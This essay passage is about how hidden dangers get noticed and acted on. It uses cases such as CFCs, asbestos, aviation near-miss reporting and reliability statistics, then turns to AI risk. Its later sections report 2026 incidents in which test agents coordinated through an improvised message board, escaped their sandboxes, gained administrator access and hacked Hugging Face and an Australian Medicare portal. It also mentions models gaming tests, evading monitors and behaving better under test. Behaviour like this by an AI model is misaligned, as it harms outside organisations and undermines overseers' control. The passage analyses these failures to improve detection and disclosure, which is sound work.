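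In the first three cases, nobody took specific measures until somebody had identified the danger. This is almost true by definition, since nobody would ban a chemical for destroying ozone before suspecting that it does. But identifying the danger didn't guarantee prompt or effective action. The first specific measures against CFCs came four years after the danger was recognized, while asbestos workers waited more than 30 years after Deane's report for rules that the government then hardly enforced.

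Four cases chosen because they are well documented cannot show which delay is usually longer. They leave out dangers that are still hidden, which may already have gone unnoticed for longer than any of these, and dangers that people dealt with in a few weeks.

### Why some dangers got a faster response

The aerosol bans suggest that the availability of easy substitutes matters a great deal. A CFC does the same damage whether it comes from a hairspray or a refrigerator, but a hairspray could use a different propellant or a hand pump, while refrigerators had no replacement that was as easy to adopt. Aerosols were also the largest target, accounting for more than half of American CFC use.

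The history of asbestos shows that having a substitute is not enough to end the use of a dangerous material quickly. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s there were alternatives for most uses of asbestos. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of these alternatives on industry cartels and on the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the diseases it caused. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, a year after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma.

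Large companies dominated both the CFC and asbestos industries. Having few producers can make an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes it easier for them to organise against one. The two industries may have responded differently because of what they stood to lose. A chemical company such as DuPont could hope to sell whatever replaced CFCs, although OpenMind notes that the industry was still reluctant in 1988. A company that owned asbestos mines had no such prospect. The asteroid surveys faced no comparable opposition, because nobody makes money from asteroids, but they still needed funding, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin.

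Being able to trace a person's illness to its cause did not always lead to quick action, and governments could sometimes act without it. Smoking made it hard to prove that asbestos had caused a particular lung cancer. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50, so there was no clear way to divide the blame when a worker smoked. The British government did not compensate workers for lung cancer from asbestos until about 30 years after Doll's study, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Mesothelioma was much easier to trace because it is so rare without asbestos, yet this did not bring a quick ban. Nobody can trace one person's skin cancer to a spray can, but governments did not need to, because scientists could link ozone loss to CFCs as a whole.

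These explanations overlap, and four cases are too few to separate them. The flood insurance case also differs from the others because it relies on individual owners, whose policies lapse as soon as they stop paying, whereas nobody has to decide again each year to stop using CFCs once a government has banned them. In Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, Kousky suggests that governments could use the public attention that follows a disaster to make insurance compulsory with less political opposition, though she expects that making sure households kept their policies would be harder.

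## Can hidden dangers be found by looking for them?

Astronomers found most of the largest near-Earth asteroids because they knew what to look for and had telescopes that could detect it. An engineer worried about an unknown flaw in an aircraft has less to guide a search, and so does a government worried about a disaster nobody has identified. If searching can still help in such cases, dangers stay hidden partly because nobody has made the effort to find them.

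### What a clean record can prove

Often the only evidence about a hidden danger is that nothing has gone wrong so far. In the 1990s some surgeons reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication absent from one series may still happen in the next. They recommended a simple formula, the rule of three, to work out how large the risk could still be.

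If an event has probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without it is $(1-p)^n$. The rule of three gives the largest $p$ at which a clean record would still be at least 5 per cent likely. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no more than 1 per cent.

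That is reassuring for a minor complication but not for a catastrophe. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If each year counts as one trial, the upper limit on the risk is 3.9 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a war for another century would be 2 per cent.

The true risk may be far lower, since the same 77 years are compatible with a risk near zero. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and equally risky, but 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was probably much more dangerous than 1995. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if the technology has changed since the record was compiled.

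*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious upper limits can mislead people who use them in later calculations. The alternative is to start from a stated probability, based on everything already known, and revise it by Bayes' rule. People who start by assuming they know nothing can still get different estimates, depending on how they represent that ignorance. After 300 trials without harm, one standard method gives a 1 in 302 risk of harm on the next trial and another gives 1 in 602.

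*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding upper limits together also gives too pessimistic a figure. Suppose none of ten complications occurred in 300 operations. Each has an upper limit of 1 per cent, and adding them gives 10 per cent. But the same 300 operations were free of all ten, so the upper limit for having at least one of them is still 1 per cent.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

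Engineers can lengthen a system's clean record by testing it, but some systems would need an impossibly long record to show that they are safe enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that controls an aircraft in flight has to meet roughly this standard. A system that only just met the standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, they would need about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the system met the standard.

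Testers also repair the faults they find and might try to predict the final program's reliability from how quickly it improves, but finding enough faults can take far too long. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but testers would need an average of 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault because it would be so rare.

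Another approach is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two safety devices that share a cause of failure pose the same problem, and a shared flaw in software is just as hard to rule out by testing. If the flaw causes a failure once in 10 million hours, a century of continuous testing has a 92 per cent chance of missing it.

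There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if testers could check ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

A system may be extremely reliable even if nobody can show this by testing. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, even for inputs that no tester has tried. But the people who write the specification have to think of the hazard first, so a program can follow its specification perfectly and still cause an accident in a situation they didn't foresee.

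### Estimating how much is still unseen

Past incidents, even small ones, contain some information about those that have not happened yet. Suppose an airline has 200 incident reports, and 30 of them each describe a type of incident that appears in no other report. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will describe a new type is 30/200, or 15 per cent.

To see why, suppose the 200 reports had arrived in random order, so that each was equally likely to come last. The last report would have been a new type only if it was one of the 30 whose type appears once, and the chance of that is 30 in 200. If the next report comes from the same process, its chance of being new should be about the same.

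In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply this estimate to the decision to release software, asking how likely a user is to encounter a defect that no tester found. To check the method against a known answer, they simulated a program with 20 defects, each equally likely to turn up.

| Defects met by testers, counting repeats | Average estimate | True average chance of a new defect | Share of simulations in which the estimate was high enough |
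|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The average estimates are very good. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but that is true only of the average. With 25 encounters, a developer who relied on one set of tests would have underestimated the risk nearly half the time. The researchers also recommend allowing for sampling error, which a cautious developer would need to do.

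The estimate is least useful for very rare dangers. If every type in the 200 reports had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though a failure that causes one incident in 10,000 would probably not have turned up yet. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible pattern of frequencies. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof and notes that the Good–Turing estimate does work in this sense if the frequencies of the rare types follow certain regular patterns. However, nobody can confirm such a pattern among types that have never appeared.

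The estimate also depends on how people collect and sort the reports. Few bird strike reports will be unique if analysts treat every strike as one type, but many will be if they sort the strikes by species and airport. Public lists of software defects usually have one entry for each defect, no matter how many users encountered it, so nearly every defect looks unique. A search is also limited to what its method can detect. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses the same estimate to decide when automated software testing has gone on long enough, but its guarantee covers only errors that the testing tool could have triggered.

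Even a perfect estimate would not measure severity, because a broken reading light and a cracked wing each count as one report. The new types might all be trivial, or one might destroy an aircraft. An airline could cut the chance of a new type from 15 to 5 per cent by finding many small problems, yet still miss its worst danger.

Comparing two searches can help estimate how many flaws both missed. If two inspectors each find 20 flaws and 10 are the same, each seems to find about half of what is there, so there are probably about 40 flaws, about 10 of which neither inspector found. This works only if the inspectors search independently. If both look in the same easy places, they will agree on almost everything and wrongly conclude that few flaws remain.

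### Near misses in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers see many dangers before anyone is hurt. In late 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the controllers on their way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, but the company had no way to pass the information to other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The danger was hidden from TWA's pilots even though another airline had already discovered it.

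In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect such reports and received none in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA could punish the people it was asking to report their own mistakes. The pilots' union said that someone other than the FAA had to receive the reports, and *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA turned to NASA because NASA had no power to regulate or punish.

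The new system started in 1976, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out its terms. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it to NASA within ten days, provided they have no other violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's staff remove names from the reports and destroy the originals. The programme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, and has received more than two million since it began.

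The United States offered immunity together with confidentiality and a new recipient for reports, so its experience can't show which mattered most. Denmark has similar protections but makes reporting compulsory for air traffic staff. They can't be punished for what they report, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality commits an offence, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, records that the Danish reports revealed many situations in which aircraft could have ended up on a runway in another's path, and that the authorities then took action. The Finnish regulator Traficom warns in *Reporting culture* that the trust behind such reporting takes a long time to build and is easy to destroy.

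Even two million reports do not show how common each danger is. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who wants immunity has more reason to do so than one who only saw something odd. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* therefore advises caution about statistics that rely only on the number of reports. Crews who die in accidents also file no reports. These gaps weaken a Good–Turing estimate too, because the next report may not resemble the next incident.

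Someone also has to act on the reports. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to the public radio station KBIA (2025). The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time, according to the trade magazine FlightGlobal.

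The record amounts to about 13 close encounters a day, none of which ended in a collision before the accident. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision in each encounter was no more than about one in 5,000. At 13 encounters a day, a chance that high would mean nearly one collision a year, so three years without one were poor evidence that the route was safe.

The total of 15,214 close encounters does not by itself prove that the FAA should have expected a collision. Such encounters always look ominous after an accident, and only a comparison with other airports would show whether the number was unusual. But NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that local controllers and helicopter operators had also raised concerns about known areas of conflict, and that the FAA did not act on their recommendations. The helicopter route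 passed directly beneath a path that airliners used to approach the airport. The FAA was supposed to review such routes every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had done so, and staff looked at near-collisions one at a time, according to Gizmodo. The reporting system worked, but the FAA failed to analyze the reports properly and lacked the willingness to act on them.

### Flaws that attackers look for too

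Software flaws differ from natural hazards because an attacker can exploit them before the software's maker finds them. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied more than 200 exploits for such flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before public disclosure. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a collection.

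As with the two inspectors, so little overlap suggests that many flaws remained undiscovered. It might also mean that different groups were searching different programs. The data end in 2016, before AI systems could search large amounts of code, so they are best treated as historical evidence.

Faster searching helps defenders only if repairs keep up. Suppose a program's maker would find a flaw 48 months after release, attackers would find it after 60, and a repair takes 3 months. The maker finishes the repair in month 51, nine months before the attackers find the flaw. Now suppose AI systems make both searches ten times as fast. The maker still finds the flaw first, after 4.8 months rather than the attackers' 6, but the repair still takes 3 months and is not ready until month 7.8. Users are exposed for nearly two months.

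The maker could avoid this by cutting the repair time to one month, or by searching before release, when attackers do not yet have the program. But a team that learns of 100 flaws a month and can repair only 40 will have 720 unrepaired flaws after a year, and would do better to repair the most dangerous first than to look for more. Users also have to install each repair, and attackers can learn from a published repair that there was a flaw. AI could shorten the noticing delay for everyone while leaving defenders with most of the acting delay.

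### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Even a complete historical record can mislead people about the worst dangers, because they can only look back on a history that they survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of striking each of 1,000 planets like the Earth over some long period, and that it strikes 500 of them. If intelligent life later exists on all the planets that escape but on only 10 per cent of those struck, 550 planets will have observers. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, will have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9 per cent as the true rate would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no observers would find it in their history.

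Whether a clean record is therefore worthless depends on whether observers may count their own existence as evidence, which is disputed. A planet has a 50 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe if the risk is 50 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance if the risk is 1 per cent. An outsider who watched a single planet escape would therefore have evidence of almost two to one for the lower risk. If the planet's inhabitants may count their own existence as evidence, they can reason in the same way. If they must take it for granted, they can consider only what share of planets with observers have a clean record. That share is 91 per cent at the higher risk and 99.9 per cent at the lower, so a clean record hardly favours either.

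The effect is strongest for catastrophes that leave nobody to observe them. Most of the disasters discussed so far killed a small part of the population, and survivors could record them. For asteroids, we also have evidence that does not depend on anyone having survived, such as craters on the Moon and surveys of objects that have not hit the Earth. We have no comparable evidence for catastrophes that a technological society might cause, because we know of no such society other than our own.

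### Putting a number on the unforeseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example by causing extinction. He put the total risk from all sources at about 1 in 6, so unforeseen human-made risks made up roughly a fifth of it.

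There is good reason to include a number for unforeseen risks in an estimate of total risk, because leaving them out treats them as zero, which is almost certainly too low. A careful list made in 1920 of ways people might destroy civilisation would probably not have included nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

Choosing 1 in 30 over 1 in 300 is much harder to defend. No existential catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases from which to calculate a frequency. The Good–Turing estimate needs at least a few incidents, and even then it would not show which new types could be fatal. The estimate for unforeseen dangers should also fall whenever somebody identifies one, because that danger moves to another line of the table, even though the world is no safer. Ord's figure is best understood as a judgment that other well-informed people could reasonably put several times higher or lower.

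The difference can still affect what people should do. Ord's figures imply a one in five chance that the threat is missing from the planners' list, and at those odds the general measure in the earlier example was better than the specific one. If the unforeseen risk is 1 in 300 and the others stay the same, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, and the planners should buy the specific measure.

Researchers can use smaller disasters to test how well forecasters estimate the share that goes unforeseen. They could take the risk lists that governments published 10 or 20 years ago and count how many of the worst events since then were missing from them. A forecaster who had estimated that share well several times would deserve more trust about unforeseen risks, but still not much about a catastrophe larger than any on record.

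## Which risks from advanced AI are hidden

Ord's table lists artificial intelligence separately from unforeseen dangers. People have been warning about it since at least 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that machines might take control. By late 2026 the leading companies were publishing tests of what their systems could do, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. AI as a whole is therefore a visible risk, but people can know that it is dangerous without knowing every way it could cause harm.

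### Sorting the risks

| Kind | Example | From whom it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A model that breaks into computers in published tests | Hardly anyone who follows the subject |
| Undetected | A flaw in the barriers around a model, or an ability that no test has brought out | The developer, and usually everyone else |
| Misread | Alerts that staff take for a minor fault | The managers who could stop the work |
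| Unimagined | A kind of harm that is on nobody's list | Everyone |
| Concealed | A criminal's plan to misuse a model, or an incident that a company keeps to itself | The victims, governments and the public |
| Poorly understood | Misalignment, or a slow loss of human skills and influence | Everyone, as far as its size and likelihood are concerned |

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers often see small examples, such as a model that looks up the answers to a test instead of working them out. They can't yet say how likely a far more capable system is to do something similar with much worse results.

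Some poorly understood harms could build up slowly. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that people might become less capable as they leave more of their work to machines. They recommend tracking attention span, numeracy and literacy to detect any decline.

The unimagined row can't have a real example, because any risk that someone can name has already been imagined. The concealed row could also include the models themselves, since a model might behave better in tests than in use.

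Companies sometimes don't disclose a danger they know of. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding, going back to mid-May 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing, so the public could not know about the incident until somebody else published it. OpenAI replied that the incident resembled others it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events.

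### What tests can miss

AI companies rely on capability tests to argue that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that such tests set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools or more attempts.

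In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, exploited only 5 per cent of the examples of a common software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. It is still just as hard to interpret the result when a model fails a test. As with the surgeons' clean records, a long run of failures puts an upper limit on the model's chance of success, but only when it has the same tools and instructions.

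Developers also hope that tests will reveal a weaker ability before a dangerous one appears, which would give them time to prepare. Suppose they test every four months. If the dangerous ability appears six months after the weaker one, they will have at least two months' warning. If it appears after only three months, there is a one in four chance that both abilities will appear between two tests, without warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on any gap, because a single cause might produce both abilities at the same time.

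They are somewhat more hopeful about tests for misuse by people. For these tests, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, and they may have access to a version without safety training. Testers lose much of this advantage if attackers steal the model or its developer publishes it. Testers can't make this comparison for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

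Testers also look only for harms they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might identify biological threats that people had missed and so had not written tests for.

A similar but smaller incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents left messages for one another, got out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of material that would help them with the test. OpenAI had anticipated unauthorised internet access and put controls in place against it, but it had not expected the agents to coordinate.

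After the attack, OpenAI wrote a test of how readily a model would compromise the computers around it during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That is encouraging for people who use ChatGPT, but OpenAI knew to measure the tendency only because the attack had happened.

Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental for any method that judges a model only by its observed behaviour. They may be right, but a test can be useful without proving that a model is safe. They accept that a bad result can at least mark the point by which a developer must act.

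### Power that developers do not recognise

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. They worry that a team might deploy such a system without recognising how powerful it is.

The team might not assess the system, or might assess it wrongly, and so release it when it already has this power. The system might also gain the power after release, and its developers could miss the change because they had too little information about the system, paid too little attention to the information they had, or failed to anticipate what would happen.

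Sometimes no single team could notice the risk. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, one group runs a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns of the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Both groups might have tested their own work beforehand and found nothing wrong.

Underestimating a system's power also undermines the work on its safety, because developers will prepare only for small accidents. Critch and Krueger add that humans could not survive in most of the conditions the Earth might be in, so a vast change made without planning for human survival would probably be fatal.

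The point about safety work is convincing and also applies to much weaker systems. The point about survival is more speculative, because it depends on what changes the system would make, and nobody has built such a system to study. Critch and Krueger thought the AI systems of 2020 posed no risk of this kind, and none of the incidents disclosed in 2026 came close to it.

A check just before deployment may also come too late. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that people could lose control of a powerful system during training or while its developer used it internally.

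### Wei Dai's argument

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that solving the problems everyone can see might make the hidden ones more dangerous. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers understand some AI safety problems, while others are obscure to them.
2. They are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, while a problem they understand is unsolved.
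3. They may well deploy it while an obscure problem is unsolved, because they don't see a reason to wait.
4. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings deployment closer.
5. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems.

If all this is true, research on well-understood problems may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or even make one more likely. Research on obscure problems does not have this drawback. Dai thinks that making an obscure problem clear to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait. He also expects such problems to be neglected, since problems that leaders don't understand are often obscure to researchers and funders too.

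*Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of problems he has tried to make clearer, includes the risks that AI could give people powers that corrupt their values and that AI systems could manipulate people even when nobody intends it. Dai doubts that even a great effort could make every problem on the list clear to everyone who matters. He suggests that it might be more effective to convince leaders of the simpler point that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders would then need a better reason to go ahead than having solved the problems they know about. Planners are similarly advised to leave some probability for threats missing from their list.

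Many readers doubted that leaders would delay deploying AI even to fix problems they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if they knew it had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If leaders would deploy regardless, solving a known problem removes one danger without making deployment happen sooner.

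Dai attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano a different reply, that work on an understood problem may be a necessary step towards solving an obscure one. Researchers may gain skills they will need for far more capable systems by learning to make today's models do what people want, for example by training them on human ratings of their answers. Dai would ask whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

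A small calculation shows how much depends on the leaders' patience. Let $a$ be the chance that the understood problem causes a catastrophe if leaders deploy without solving it, and $b$ the same chance for the obscure problem. Both are small enough to add together. Let $w$ be the chance that leaders wait for a solution to the understood problem, and $s$ the chance that researchers solve the obscure one during that wait. If researchers solve the understood problem quickly, leaders deploy at once and the risk is $b$. If they solve it slowly, the risk is

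$$(1-w)(a+b) + w(1-s)b.$$

Solving the understood problem quickly is the worse choice only if

$$w > \frac{a}{a + sb}.$$

Suppose the two problems are equally dangerous. If the wait is certain to be long enough to solve the obscure one, leaders must be more than 50 per cent likely to wait. If there is only a one in five chance of solving it in that time, they must be more than 83 per cent likely to wait. If the chance is still one in five but the obscure problem is ten times as dangerous as the understood one, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

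Researchers may learn things from the understood problem that help with the obscure one, and the calculation leaves this out. If Christiano's reply is right, the thresholds should be higher.

### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

Hugging Face noticed the attack of 11 to 13 July and ended it two days later without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests. On 20 July it connected its agents with the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the test. It told the public on 21 July.

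Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a company server, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline and then blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw.

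The leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not yet understood that agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI took 55 days, counting from 26 May, to recognise how serious the problem was. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. An outsider would need to see the other alerts staff were handling to judge how clear those signals were at the time. OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

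On 18 June another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Neither of them knew about the break-in for the first 54 days, and the government remained unaware for another 30. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

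The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament in November, reports that the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor because the agent had not reached any patient records. But the flaw still existed when government staff confirmed it on 15 September, so someone with worse intentions could have used it before then.

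Anthropic found its incidents only after hearing about OpenAI's. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's test records for about three months. Anthropic says that it began to review those records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

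| Incident | Time until the developer recognised it | Time from then until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 54 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, April | At least 12 weeks | 3 days |

These figures probably understate the usual delay, because they cover only incidents that somebody has found. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* says the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months.

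Earlier disclosure by one company might have helped the others. OpenAI's staff saw agents getting onto the internet in May, and Anthropic might have searched its own records sooner if it had known. In a similar case, the crew of TWA Flight 514 repeated a mistake that another airline had already discovered. In September OpenAI published six examples of misaligned behaviour, some of which it had discovered on 25 May. It also promised to report future cases sooner, even before it had fully dealt with them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

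Companies can sometimes notice an incident within minutes. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run still continued for about two and a half hours, so most of the delay in stopping it came after OpenAI had noticed the incident.

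The company's review then found similar cases that the monitoring system had rated as less serious than they were. In some of them, the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, and the system treated this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out. This is the same kind of mistake as treating an escalator fire that kills nobody as proof that such fires are harmless.

### Did known problems hold back deployment?

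Events in 2026 give some support to Dai's expectation that leaders will wait when they understand a problem. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Anthropic temporarily halted training after its own incidents, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), though that is a short summary written by an AI system. OpenAI paused training again after the incident of 20 September. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

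Other evidence supports the readers who doubted that leaders would wait. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, less than seven weeks after it traced the July attack to its own agents. Astra belongs to the same family as a research model whose agents regained administrator access to an OpenAI server on 19 July. OpenAI says that the two models had different later-stage training, and its products have safeguards that the July tests lacked. It could argue that it had solved the problem for the version it released, but it was still investigating what its agents had done when the release began.

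The September pause fits another part of Dai's argument. OpenAI stopped training because of a problem it understood, and resumed on 1 October after making repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that the company had first set teams of agents to look for ways out of its closed environments, and had fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed before OpenAI had finished its much larger review of past activity.

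However, an 11-day pause is far too short to solve the kind of problem on Dai's list. If the chance of solving an obscure problem in that time is 1 in 100, and it is as dangerous as the understood one, fixing the understood problem slowly would be better than fixing it quickly only if leaders were more than 99 per cent likely to wait for the fix. Leaving OpenAI's network flaws unrepaired would therefore have done little to help with obscure problems. Dai's argument might still apply to a problem that delayed deployment for years, but none of the pauses in 2026 lasted nearly that long.

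His advice to make obscure problems clearer has better support, because two AI companies took much longer to notice a problem than to act on it. OpenAI's agents had been using a message board for about two months before the responsible leaders understood what it meant, and the leaders then stopped the test within a day. Anthropic's leaders suspended their cyber tests on the day the review found signs of internet access.

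Leaders may act quickly only on dangers that have already caused an embarrassing incident. Unlike a break-in, the gradual corruption of people's values has no date, no victim and no flaw that engineers can repair. Even leaders who fully understood that problem might not know what to pause or when it would be safe to resume.

Outsiders also found it hard to check whether the known problems had been fixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

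## Preparing for AI risks that cannot yet be described

Governments usually decide which emergencies to prepare for by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Nobody can estimate either well for an AI risk that nobody has described, and an official ranking may leave such a risk out. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind its public risk register, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

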